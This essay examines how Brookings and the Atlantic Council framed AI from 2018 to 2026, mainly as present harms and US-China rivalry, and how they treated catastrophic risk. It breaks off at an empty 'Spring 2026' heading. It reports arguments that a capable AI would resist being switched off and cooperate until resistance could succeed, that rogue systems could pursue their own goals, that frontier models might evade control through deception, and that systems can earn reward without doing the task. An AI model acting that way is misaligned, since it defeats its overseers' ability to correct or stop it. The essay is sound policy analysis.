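# Why Brookings and the Atlantic Council Framed AI as Present Harms and Great-Power Competition

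## Background: the two institutions and the dispute over which AI risks matter

The Brookings Institution and the Atlantic Council are large think tanks in Washington, D.C., that study many subjects, including artificial intelligence. For years, most of their AI work dealt with either visible harms, such as biased algorithms, lost privacy, disinformation and lost jobs, or American rivalry with China. They published far less about the risk of a catastrophe caused by the most advanced systems, though a few of their writers addressed it early. This gap became harder to overlook in May 2023, when hundreds of prominent people, many of them AI researchers, put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as nuclear war.

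### What a think tank does

Think tanks employ researchers to study public problems and present the results to people who can act on them. Bateman and Cuéllar (2026), in *Inside the Hidden World of Think Tanks*, place the sector between government and business, close to universities and the press but distinct from both. Cuéllar is president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank, and Bateman hosts its podcast. On their account, think tanks exert influence through people as much as through publications. Jake Sullivan developed his "foreign policy for the middle class" at Carnegie and then took it into the White House as Joe Biden's national security adviser. The general public mostly encounters think-tank scholars in the news, because reporters rely on them for expertise. The most important readers are a smaller group of officials, legislators and their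 staff, who may want an argument within days for an upcoming hearing.

Those readers do not pay for the research. Brookings lists individuals, foundations, corporations and governments among its funders, which is a typical mix. Cuéllar concedes that some would-be donors want a particular conclusion for their money, and that some scholars in the field give in to them. He says Carnegie turns such donors down. He also admits that think tanks feel pressure to be relevant. They like to show that they attended the important meetings and briefed the right people, and a scholar who wants an official's approval may hesitate to tell that official he is wrong.

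### The two institutions

Brookings dates from 1916. It exists to equip "decisionmakers with nonpartisan research and policy strategies", according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), in which its president, Cecilia Rouse, describes research as an input to better policy. It employed 603 people in 2024 and spent $107.7 million in the year to June 2025, according to its tax filing, the *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. Five research programmes carry out most of its work: Economic Studies, Global Economy and Development, Foreign Policy, Governance Studies, and Brookings Metro, which studies cities and regions.

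Several Brookings units work on AI. The oldest with a large share of that work is the Center for Technology Innovation, which Brookings opened in 2010 and Nicol Turner Lee directs. Brookings launched it as a leading part of an institution-wide priority, "growth through innovation", so its original purpose was to promote technology. The Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative coordinates work across seven centers, which Brookings' *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology* lists. Their subjects include education, African growth, market regulation and China. In January 2025, Brookings announced Elham Tabassi as the initiative's director. She had been chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that writes technical standards. The Foreign Policy program handles military AI and China, mainly through its Strobe Talbott Center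 for Security, Strategy, and Technology and its John L. Thornton China Center. Economic Studies looks at who adopts AI and how that affects growth and markets.

The tax filing gives a rough idea of how small the central AI office is. Brookings spent $1.6 million on all its cross-programme initiatives, including the AI initiative, which was under 2 per cent of its $89.4 million programme spending. This figure excludes most of Brookings' AI work, which is in the budgets of the individual programmes, so specialists in other subjects did much of that work.

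The Atlantic Council grew out of a request by Secretary of State Dean Rusk in July 1961, weeks before the Berlin Wall went up. He asked a group of statesmen to create a single independent voice for the transatlantic alliance, according to *The Atlantic Council at 65, the US at 250*, by John F.W. Rogers, who chairs the council, and Frederick Kempe, who runs it. They still define its mission as galvanising American leadership alongside allies. *Atlantic Council*, an entry in the On Think Tanks directory, lists 277 staff in 2025. The council's AI work centres on its Technology Programs, which comprise the GeoTech Center, the Digital Forensic Research Lab, the Cyber Statecraft Initiative, the Democracy + Tech Initiative and the Capacity Building Initiative. In 2025 the Technology Programs relaunched a GeoTech Commission on AI, whose primary goal, according to the council, is to enable the United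 States and its allies to lead in the technology. Other parts of the council also write about AI, including the Global China Hub and Forward Defense, which follows military technology.

The Atlantic Council depends more on each year's donors than Brookings does, because it has far smaller net assets to draw on. Brookings had net assets of $509.9 million in mid-2025. It says gifts and grants make up more than 80 per cent of its annual revenue, but the share is about two-thirds in its tax filing, which also counts $34.6 million of investment income. Contributions made up nearly all of the Atlantic Council's $69.9 million revenue in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Atlantic Council Of The U S Inc*, and its net assets were $66.6 million. Its revenue had more than tripled from $22.1 million in 2014.

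### Whose view a "framing" is

Neither institution has an official view of AI. Brookings takes no positions on issues and attributes the conclusions in everything it publishes solely to the authors, who have the final say over method and content. The Atlantic Council's *Intellectual Independence Policy* contains the same rule and requires donors to accept the council's control over the content of work they sponsor. "Brookings framed AI as a matter of present harms" is therefore shorthand for a pattern across many authors, which a single article can neither establish nor refute. The subjects also vary widely. For example, ten items that the Atlantic Council filed under artificial intelligence between mid-January and early March 2024 touched on Chinese technical standards, hacking, Ukraine's software industry, military planning and small businesses in the United Arab Emirates.

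Nobody tells a China specialist what to conclude about AI, but a think tank can still influence which views its work tends to express. Its leaders choose which specialists to hire, which centers to open and which dialogues to host. Guyer wrote in Vox that think tanks rarely take institutional views but do have leanings, and called the Atlantic Council pro-NATO by design.

### The terms of the dispute

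A frame is a way of presenting an issue that defines the problem, who causes it and what should be done. Three frames matter here.

The first is present harms, meaning damage that deployed AI already does or is about to do, such as discrimination, privacy loss, disinformation and job loss. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) give the example of the Dutch tax authority, which used AI-generated risk profiles to wrongly accuse families of fraud. Its repayment demands pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty.

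Great-power competition is rivalry among the strongest states, here mainly the United States and China, for military, economic and technological advantage. People who frame AI this way usually fear that their own country will fall behind.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm from misuse, accident or loss of control. Existential risk is the subset that threatens human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential. Arguments about both focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

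The same system can look quite different under each frame. Take a frontier model that is very good at writing and repairing software:

| Frame | The problem | Who causes it | What should be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms | Firms stop hiring junior programmers, and careless AI-written code exposes customers' data | Companies that deploy the model without checking its work | Audits, privacy law, retraining |
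| Great-power competition | China gets an equal or better model and turns it on American networks | The Chinese state, and slow adoption at home | Export controls on chips, faster military adoption, shared standards with allies |
| Catastrophic risk | Criminals use the model to bring down power grids, or the model slips out of its operators' control | Malicious users, and developers whose safety methods lag behind their models | Tests before release, restricted access, limits on the pace of development |

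All three rows could be true at once. What a frame decides is which of them gets a scholar's year or a committee's hearing.

### Outside events, 2022–2026

The institutions' output makes sense only against what was happening around them. Seven events matter most.

- **November 2022.** OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that brought large language models, systems that learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it, to the general public.
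- **March 2023.** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale dangers from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to "pause giant AI experiments". It wanted at least six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. "Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?" the signatories asked, and also whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes both questions. Two others in the same passage of the letter concerned propaganda and the automation of jobs, so even this document did not keep to one frame.
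- **May 2023.** The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, issued the one-sentence extinction statement. "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", it begins, and it ends by setting that risk "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than 100 professors of AI signed, by the count of Brauner and Chan, along with company executives.
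- **November 2023.** Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm.
- **February 2025.** France held the AI Action Summit in Paris, where policymakers moved away from existential risk, as Brookings noted.
- **April 2026.** Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, restricted its new Mythos model to selected organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software.
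- **September 2026.** The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on Saturday, September 12, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI were among the leaders who spoke up. They had not settled how to do it. Their proposals relied on cooperation between companies and on some government regulation, and Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed the obstacles: competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Donald Trump.

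The extinction statement set off the argument most relevant to Brookings and the Atlantic Council. Brauner and Chan, who had volunteered to help draft it and gather signatures, most often heard the objection that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI does now. They replied that both problems arise because engineers do not know how to make AI systems behave reliably as intended, and because competition pushes organisations to deploy the systems before anyone has checked them. As an example of unintended behaviour, they cited an American health system whose algorithm used past spending as a proxy for medical need. This disadvantaged Black patients, on whom hospitals had historically spent less. They argued that a far more capable system with a similarly mistaken goal would do far more harm.

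That is a good argument for studying the two together, and some remedies, such as independent audits, would help with both. But it does not settle how to divide attention between them. Brauner and Chan acknowledge that the work sometimes differs, and two problems with the same cause can still compete for research funding and senators' time.

### Five explanations

Five things could explain why Brookings and the Atlantic Council divided their attention as they did: sound judgement, the threat from China, staff, donors and audience. Their authors could cite the first two in their own defence, and sometimes did. The other three are pressures that could have produced the same output whether or not those reasons were good. Several of these explanations may be true together.

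1. **Sound judgement.** The authors weighed the evidence and concluded that harms already under way had a better claim on limited attention than dangers nobody had yet seen.
2. **The China threat.** They believed that a Chinese lead in AI would be a larger or nearer danger than an accident or a system out of control.
3. **Staff.** The institutions hired people trained in law, economics, regional studies and defence, who saw in AI the problems they already knew how to study.
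4. **Donors.** Technology companies, governments and foundations paid for some kinds of AI research and not for others.
5. **Audience.** Officials and legislators want proposals that they can use within their powers and timetable, and the professional norm of policy relevance steered authors towards problems that came with such proposals.

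## What the two institutions wrote about AI before ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, the most prominent Brookings writers on AI discussed in places the fear that people might lose control of it, and concluded that ordinary law and policy could deal with that risk. The Atlantic Council's main technology report of the period was about geopolitics and covered AI as one of several technologies.

Most of the texts below are included because they were prominent. Brookings' president co-wrote two of them, for example, and a commission convened by the Atlantic Council produced another. One working paper is included because it departs from the pattern. This selection cannot show what share of either institution's output dealt with each danger. Measuring that would require a content analysis that sorted every publication by the same rules.

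### The order of the risks

West and Allen (2018) wrote *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world* to explain AI to policymakers. Darrell West ran the Governance Studies programme at Brookings, and John Allen, a retired Marine general, was the institution's president. They described AI as already here and surveyed its uses in finance, national security, health care, criminal justice, transport and cities. They then discussed four problems: bias, ethics and transparency, legal liability, and researchers' poor access to data, which is an obstacle to building more AI rather than a danger of it.

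West and Allen's nine recommendations had a similar slant. Better access to data came first and more federal research money second. Bias was seventh, human oversight eighth, and malicious use and cybersecurity ninth. They also criticised European data rules for holding back European manufacturers. They still thought AI was important, and wrote that it might become "the single most influential human innovation in history". Two months later, Brookings held an event called *The Dawn of a New Era* (2018), with one panel on security and another on transport, health care and resource management.

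In July 2020, West and Allen published *Turning Point*, a book that gave a chapter each to health care, education, transport, e-commerce and defence, then covered ethics, responsible AI and the public backlash against technology. Defence got 52 pages, more than twice as many as any other sector. The book had no chapter on advanced AI, but its opening chapter, *What Is AI?* (2020), listed more problems than their 2018 report and added human control to the list.

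| Position | 2018 report | 2020 book, opening chapter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access to data | Governance: who decides about new technology |
| 2 | Bias | Ethics and transparency |
| 3 | Ethics and transparency | Bias |
| 4 | Legal liability | Privacy and cybersecurity |
| 5 | | Offensive uses, such as deepfakes |
| 6 | | Legal liability |
| 7 | | Geopolitics |
| 8 | | Human control |

That chapter had about four pages on privacy, mostly lists of what Amazon, Google, Facebook and others know about their users, and about a page and a half on human control.

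### Losing control, and the answer to it

West and Allen seem to have saved the gravest matter, human control, for last. They called it "the ultimate AI issue" and said it lay beyond privacy, fairness and geopolitics. They mostly had in mind a gradual loss of control, in which algorithms would take over so many decisions that hidden or indecipherable code would replace individual judgement. They cited the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that an algorithm could come to understand people well enough to manipulate or replace them. They mentioned superintelligence, meaning a machine far more intelligent than any human, only in passing, when they noted the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction of it and remarked that sentient machines no longer seemed far-fetched.

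They did not think any of this called for a new kind of policy. They argued that people could keep control of the technology through regulation, legal liability, corporate self-policing and public pressure, and that with these tools there was "little reason to fear" it. As an example, they cited *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the astronaut Dave deactivates the computer HAL after it turns murderous.

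HAL is an odd example to find reassuring, because it kills four of the five astronauts before it is shut down. The example also assumes that people could switch off a dangerous system, which is the point in dispute. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, had argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Such a system might cooperate while it was weak and resist only when resistance would succeed. The existence of an off switch does not answer this argument, though Bostrom could be wrong for other reasons. For instance, engineers might build systems that do not pursue goals so single-mindedly.

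The chapter has the same gap elsewhere. West and Allen wrote, "As long as these systems conform to human-based values, there is little risk", and then turned to the harm that poor design and biased data can do. Researchers who worry about catastrophe could accept that sentence, but they doubt that anyone knows how to make a system much more capable than its makers conform to those values.

The remedies suited the software West and Allen had in mind. Their 2018 section on "human oversight and control" repeated three rules from the computer scientist Oren Etzioni: AI should obey the laws that apply to people, disclose that it is a machine, and keep confidential information confidential. West later told Andy Fitch, in an interview for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, that programmers should annotate their code as they write it, so that others can see the value choices in it. That would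 help with a conventional program, but much less with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by training rather than written by a programmer.

Fitch also mentioned "existential dangers" in a long question about public distrust of AI. West replied by talking about corporate ethicists, review boards and local limits on facial recognition. That reply is only weak evidence that West was unconcerned about existential dangers, because the question raised half a dozen other worries and West ended the interview by warning that bad decisions could let developments "spiral out of control rather quickly". According to a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the book distinguished the narrow AI then in use from artificial general intelligence, software with roughly human mental abilities, which was still only an aspiration. That distinction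 may be one reason for the lack of urgency.

The most direct exchange came in *Why the World Is at a Turning Point with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 Brookings webinar about the book. A viewer asked how to stop AI from becoming an instrument of evil if not everyone accepted the same policies. According to the transcript, Allen acknowledged that audiences around the world worried about losing control of the technology. He traced the worry to Hollywood and its "rogue robots that enslave humanity", and called the book optimistic because "humans are still in charge of the technology". He said societies had always dealt with the problems of new technologies through laws and regulations, and would do so again.

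Allen also wanted the United States to talk with China, Russia and others about voluntary limits on AI, modelled on past arms control agreements, and he said it was already behind in doing so. Brookings had by then begun a dialogue on AI with Tsinghua University in Beijing. People who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI have asked for much the same thing as Allen, but his reasons were military. He and West had warned in 2018 of "hyperwar", fighting at machine speed, in which the side that decides fastest usually wins. Requiring a human to approve each strike slows an army down, and Allen expected adversaries to worry less about that approval than the United States did. In his defence writing, he treated human control as both an ethical requirement and a possible handicap against China and Russia.

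### Bias as a research programme

*Algorithmic bias detection and mitigation*, by Nicol Turner Lee, Paul Resnick and Genie Barton, was Brookings' fullest statement on discrimination. It drew on two roundtables with 40 experts from universities, companies and civil society. Brookings launched it on May 22, 2019, at an event with Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction* (Brookings 2019).

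The three authors defined bias as systematically worse outcomes for one group when no relevant difference between the groups justifies them. Their five examples covered recruiting, face analysis, bail decisions, word associations and online advertising. Amazon had dropped a recruiting tool that learned from ten years of mostly male résumés and marked down any that contained the word "women's". Three commercial face-analysis products were about 99 per cent accurate at identifying white men as male, but one misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women more than 20 per cent of the time, and the other two did so more than 34 per cent of the time. ProPublica had found that COMPAS, a program that helps judges decide on bail, gave Black defendants higher risk scores than white defendants who were equally likely to reoffend. The company that sells COMPAS disputed this, saying ProPublica had used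 the wrong measure of fairness.

The authors concluded from these cases that the problems were "empirical realities and not just theoretical concerns". They meant only that researchers had measured discrimination by algorithms, though out of context the phrase could be read as dismissing catastrophic risk. Their remedies included updating civil rights law to cover digital practices, letting companies use sensitive data such as race to look for bias, and having companies write a bias impact statement.

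Five weeks after the launch, Turner Lee (2019) cited the report in written testimony to the House Financial Services Committee. Brookings continued to cover the subject in *AI and Bias*, a series she led. One instalment, *Fairness in algorithmic decision making*, covered credit, hiring, insurance and criminal sentencing. West led a companion series, *AI Governance*, whose description named education, transport, health care and finance. A series matters more than a single article here because it gives outside scholars an ongoing opportunity to write on its subject.

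The remit of Brookings' wider AI initiative could have extended further. Brookings described the capabilities and implications of many new technologies as "still largely unknown" in a description reproduced in AllSides' *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative* (2020). It wanted new rules to incorporate the ideals of economic and national security, transparency, fairness and inclusion. It did not name safety from the technology itself, although a generous reading could include that under security.

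### The Atlantic Council's competition frame

The Atlantic Council's closest counterpart to *Turning Point* was the May 2021 report of its first GeoTech Commission. The commission's full name was the Commission on the Geopolitical Impacts of New Technologies and Data, so AI was only part of its subject. The report covered seven areas, in this order: leadership in science and technology, secure data and communications, trust in the digital economy, supply chains, global health, space operations and the future of work.

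The commission listed leadership first among its seven areas and covered present harms under trust and work. Advanced AI was not a separate area. The commission did address large-scale catastrophe, as it reported during the COVID-19 pandemic and made protection against disease one of the seven areas. But a list of areas is only weak evidence of what a long report contains, and the commission may still have discussed the control of AI.

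Rivalry with China was the council's most visible theme in AI, but not its only one. Mathew Burrows and Julian Mueller-Kaler's *Smart Partnerships amid Great Power Competition*, published in January 2021, had AI, China and "digital sovereignty" in its subtitle. Peter Engelke's *AI, Society, and Governance*, a 2020 introduction to the subject, had a broader, social emphasis.

### An alignment paper at Brookings

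The clearest exception was *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022), a working paper that Brookings' Center on Regulation and Markets published in May 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT. It addressed the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue, and which is the central technical worry of those who fear losing control of AI. Anton Korinek was an economist at Brookings and the University of Virginia, and Avital Balwit was at Oxford.

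The Brookings paper "Aligned with Whom?" distinguishes two kinds of alignment by whose goals count. Direct alignment is about whether a system does what the person or company operating it wants. Social alignment is about whether it also serves the goals of everyone else, including people it harms without harming its operator. A video app that keeps viewers watching until three in the morning may do exactly what its owner wants but be badly aligned with society.

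Failures of direct alignment mainly require more robust engineering. Failures of social alignment usually come from conflicts between individual and group interests, so better engineering alone will not remove them. Korinek and Balwit argued that governments and other institutions must enforce existing norms on developers and operators and design new ones that apply directly to AI systems.

The paper covered concerns from both sides of the later dispute. Bias and pollution of the information environment fall under social alignment, while a system that does not do what its operator intends is a failure of direct alignment. The paper presented alignment to a generalist think tank's readers as a policy problem in its own right, though it was not a warning about extinction and its keywords (agency theory, delegation, governance) belong to economics.

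The paper also came partly from the specialist field. Korinek and Balwit prepared it for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, listed it among its own publications as a Brookings working paper. The exception shows that Brookings was willing to publish on alignment, but it is weaker evidence that Brookings had set out to study the subject.

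### "Ignored", "did not consider" or "sidelined"?

Whether an omission matters depends on what a policy writer could have known. By 2018 Bostrom's book was four years old, and researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere had published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which dealt with practical failures such as a system earning its reward without doing the intended task. In January 2019 Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. Someone writing about the control of AI in 2020 could therefore consult serious researchers a few miles from Brookings, although CSET studied national security broadly and its founding did not mean that Washington had taken up the risk of human extinction.

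West and Allen had even used some of this community's work. The notes to their 2018 report cite *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, whose lead author, Miles Brundage, worked at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed. They also took a figure of $1.1 billion for federal spending on AI research from Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and used it as evidence that the government was spending too little.

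In fairness, the case for the danger then rested more on argument than on observation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT, came out only two months before *Turning Point*, and the book's first chapter used systems that had won at chess, poker and Go as its examples of advanced AI.

Brookings did consider the loss of human control over AI, so "did not consider" and "ignored" are both inaccurate. Its president and a vice-president called human control the ultimate issue in AI, and the publisher's page for *Turning Point* mentions the fear of "a broad threat to humanity itself". The Korinek and Balwit paper is further evidence against "ignored". "Sidelined" is a fair description of the flagship work if it refers to the subject's prominence and not to anyone's motive. West and Allen raised loss of control but gave it little space, and they responded to the version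 shown in films instead of Bostrom's. Nothing in these texts suggests that Brookings kept anyone from writing about the subject.

The claim that the Atlantic Council sidelined catastrophic risk is harder to defend. Its commission put leadership, secure networks and supply chains ahead of any separate treatment of advanced AI. That order shows the commission's priorities, but the claim also requires evidence that the council had taken up catastrophic risk and then moved on.

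## How their treatment of catastrophic risk changed after ChatGPT

Both institutions paid more attention to catastrophic risk after ChatGPT, but Brookings did so earlier and went further. It hosted a debate on extinction risk in September 2023, less than ten months after OpenAI released the chatbot. In April 2026 Frederick Kempe, the Atlantic Council's president, called a frontier model the most consequential geopolitical warning of the moment. By September 2026 both institutions were asking their own experts about AI's danger to humanity.

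More attention to catastrophic risk can mean three things. An author may mention the risk without discussing it, argue about whether it is serious, or make recommendations that would be different if the danger did not exist. An author who gives reasons to think extinction is very unlikely still counts as arguing about the risk.

### July 2023: a panel on geopolitics

Brookings' *The geopolitics of generative AI* was a webinar on July 19, 2023, seven weeks after the extinction statement. Jessica Brandt and Chris Meserole, who ran Brookings' AI initiative, spoke with Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Yale, and Marietje Schaake of Stanford, a former member of the European Parliament. They discussed Chinese censorship, computer chips, European law and deepfakes. None of them mentioned the statement.

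Brandt first asked why China's large AI models had been "lackluster". Sacks put China two to three years behind and named three obstacles: the Communist Party's need to control what a chatbot says, poor data from a censored internet, and American limits on chip sales. But Sacks was uneasy with the premise and wanted to know which questions about AI had "nothing to do with China". She described a conference where she and Chinese scholars had discussed raising children in the age of AI, and said she saw no room for such conversations in the current political climate.

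Meserole predicted that the American debate over how to regulate AI at home would soon merge with the debate over how to keep the most advanced AI away from China. Washington had restricted chip sales to stop China from training the most capable models. He reasoned that this would achieve little if American investors could still fund Chinese AI firms, or if those firms could rent the same chips through cloud services abroad. Once the government had closed those routes, it would have to restrict the models themselves, perhaps even open ones such as Llama 2, which Meta had just released for anyone to download. To do that, officials would need to define the dangerous capabilities and test for them before a model was released.

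Testing before release is also a main demand of people who fear a catastrophe, but Meserole argued for it entirely on the grounds of rivalry with China. The two purposes would lead to different tests. A rule that keeps a dangerous capability from reaching China would not stop an American company from handling the same capability carelessly.

The panel came closest to discussing catastrophic risk when Brandt relayed viewers' questions about international cooperation. Meserole thought the best chance of a breakthrough with China was an agreement that humans, not AI, would make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A Chinese speaker had endorsed that principle at the UN Security Council the day before. Sacks added that a Chinese expert committee had included human control in its ethical guidelines in 2021.

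The catastrophic risk that AI could trigger a nuclear war shaped Meserole's advice, but his worry was about what armed forces might let AI do. He touched on whether developers could control their most capable models only in an aside, when he said that transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, are harder to align with their makers' wishes. He gave this as one reason why China had invested less in them.

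### September 2023: the extinction statement reaches Brookings

Eight weeks later, another part of Brookings, the Center on Regulation and Markets, took up catastrophic risk, which the July panel had left out, at an event titled *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). The center had published Korinek and Balwit's alignment paper the year before, and Anton Korinek moderated the event. Ben Harris, who directed Economic Studies, opened it by saying of misuse and accidents, "We cannot afford to ignore or downplay these risks."

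Korinek argued that people should think about future AI systems even though present ones already cause trouble. He reasoned that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent, so AI systems will gain power as they gain intelligence, and the damage from misuse or malfunction will grow with that power. He conceded that leading researchers did not know when the worst risks would arrive, and he took this as a reason to prepare. His argument supports the claim that the stakes are rising, but a legislator could not use it to judge how likely the worst outcome is.

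The keynote speaker was Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California with a degree in computer science. He and Korinek had signed the extinction statement. Lieu sorted the AI that Congress should care about into three groups: AI that could destroy the world; AI that could kill an individual, such as a faulty self-driving car; and AI that harms society without killing anyone, such as a biased hiring program. He called the last group the hardest. He put AI-launched nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics in the first group. He had introduced a bill to forbid AI from launching nuclear weapons and was working on another about engineered pandemics. MIT professor Kevin Esvelt had asked students to use chatbots to work out how to design a harmful virus, and Lieu said they found a way in about an hour.

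Lieu did not think Congress could pass a separate law for every harmful use of AI. He had learned how slowly Congress works when a bill on facial recognition alone took him more than two years to write. He wanted a national commission to recommend what to regulate and how, partly because he doubted that Congress could yet define what it would be regulating, and partly because nobody knew which of the predicted harms would occur.

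Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told the panel why he had organised the statement. Many academics were worried, and ChatGPT had persuaded many of them that very advanced AI was closer than they had thought, but they were afraid to say so. He then set out four sources of catastrophe:

- **Malicious use**, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon.
- **Accidents** at careless organisations, comparable to a meltdown at a nuclear plant.
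- **Competitive pressure**, which leads developers to cut corners on safety and society to hand over more and more decisions.
- **Rogue AI**, meaning systems that acquire goals of their own and pursue them against human wishes.

For the next few years, the man behind the extinction statement gave priority to dangers that come from people and institutions, such as malicious use and competitive pressure. He ranked these above accidents and above rogue AI, the Hollywood machine rebellion that John Allen had dismissed in 2020.

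Hendrycks also considered the race to develop AI one of the main dangers, whereas people who worry about great-power competition usually treat progress by a rival such as China as a reason to speed up. In his account, each developer reasons that if it slows down, a less scrupulous one will take the lead, so all of them move faster than they would like. He cited OpenAI, which began as a non-profit and later needed to raise capital, and Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety but, he said, ended up behaving in much the same way. In the long run, the economy could move too fast for anyone to oversee, leaving humans only nominally in charge even without any machine scheming against them.

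Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, disagreed with nearly all of this. He thought licensing, chip tracking and global oversight bodies would replace a hypothetical existential risk with a real one, a worldwide system of control over computing. He also thought they would fail. China had 227 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and the United States had 118. The United Arab Emirates had just released Falcon-180B, an open model larger than Meta's, and no American regulator could recall it. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and violated it on a huge scale. Thierer said the federal government already had 434 agencies, and those responsible for medicines, cars and aircraft were regulating AI in their own fields. He wanted them to deal with real harms instead of "hypothetical things pulled from the pages of sci-fi novels".

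Hendrycks replied that most of the supercomputers in that ranking relied on ordinary processors that matter little for AI, while American companies dominated the specialised chips that do. He drew the opposite lesson from Falcon, that if models can come from anywhere, governments should control the chips, which come from very few places. The treaty example is harder to answer, because a signatory that wants to cheat will try. But cheating should be easier to detect in AI than in biology, where a secret laboratory can be small. Lieu had pointed out earlier in the hour that training a large model took thousands of expensive chips and a conspicuous amount of electricity.

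Gillian Hadfield, a lawyer and economist at the University of Toronto, took a position between theirs. With Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of Carnegie and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, she had proposed a national register of the largest models. Under the proposal, nobody could sell or use such a model until its developer had disclosed its size, training data, known abilities and the tests it had passed or failed. The regulator could remove a company from the register for supplying a forbidden customer. Lieu doubted that a register would tell the government much, since everyone knew which few companies could build these systems. Hadfield replied that outsiders had known a good deal about GPT-3 but knew far less about its successors. She agreed with Thierer that it was too early for detailed rules, saying, "We don't currently know what guardrails we should put in place."

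In closing, Korinek said there was a basic consensus on several points, including the depth of the dangers. He overstated the agreement on the dangers, which Thierer had just compared to science fiction. But the speakers did agree on transparency, and Thierer said he could accept some kinds of registration, so they were closer on the next practical step than on the size of the threat.

Within an hour, speakers at the Brookings event had named extinction risk, debated it and proposed laws in response. But most of this came from guests. Hendrycks, Hadfield, Thierer and Lieu all worked elsewhere, and Korinek was a nonresident fellow whose main post was at the University of Virginia. The panel also leaned towards concern, since Korinek remarked that most people on the call had signed the statement. The webinar is good evidence that Economic Studies wanted this debate at Brookings, but much weaker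 evidence of what Brookings' full-time scholars thought.

### Biden's order and the Bletchley summit

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The order addressed concerns from every frame. It required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the government, and it instructed agencies on discrimination, privacy, jobs and the use of AI in national security.

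Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?* and the Atlantic Council's *What does Biden's new executive order mean for the future of AI?* both collected short reactions from the institutions' experts, and both mainly asked whether the order would work. The Atlantic Council's introduction described the order as an attempt to change how humans use "thinking machines". That description fits the order's rules on hiring software or police cameras better than its rules on frontier models, which covered systems that might evade human control through deception. One introductory sentence proves little about the council, but it treats AI as a tool whose dangers depend on its user.

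At Bletchley, the governments discussed the safe development of frontier AI and agreed on the need for joint action, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton and a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council's GeoTech Center, discussed the next summits in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023). She urged the hosts in South Korea and France to set aside time to engage the large technology companies on safety problems "affecting communities and nations today". She compared AI safety to the moon landing and called for solutions to AI's "real and present harms".

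Hall took safety as seriously as anyone at Bletchley, but she used the word for damage that people were already suffering, while the summit's organisers had used it mainly for the risks of frontier models. Counting how often an institution's authors write "AI safety" would therefore exaggerate their interest in catastrophe.

### 2024 and 2025: governments lose interest

Governments' attention to existential risk declined in early 2025. It had held up through 2024, when South Korea hosted the second summit and leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order. At the Paris summit in February, which its organisers named for "action" instead of safety, Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities. *Are AI existential risks real and what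 should we do about them*, a Brookings essay published that July, approved of the change for the time being.

It is less clear that the two think tanks lost interest as well. Brookings published the July essay, an argument about existential risk, five months after officials in Paris had moved on from that risk. Brookings did lose Meserole, one of its most senior people on the subject, who left in late 2023 to run the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body that the leading AI companies had set up. But one departure doesn't establish a decline in output; that would take a year-by-year count of publications.

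The Atlantic Council may have had less interest in catastrophic risk to begin with. In late 2025, its president, Kempe, was still writing about AI mainly as a geopolitical contest in which the main danger was that the wrong country would win. His November 11 column, *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, described AI as the most consequential technology race since the start of the nuclear age. He thought the race would determine "how societies think, work, and make decisions" rather than who obtained a single superweapon, and he warned that China was rapidly building AI into surveillance, manufacturing and its armed forces.

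### Spring 2026: Mythos and the pope

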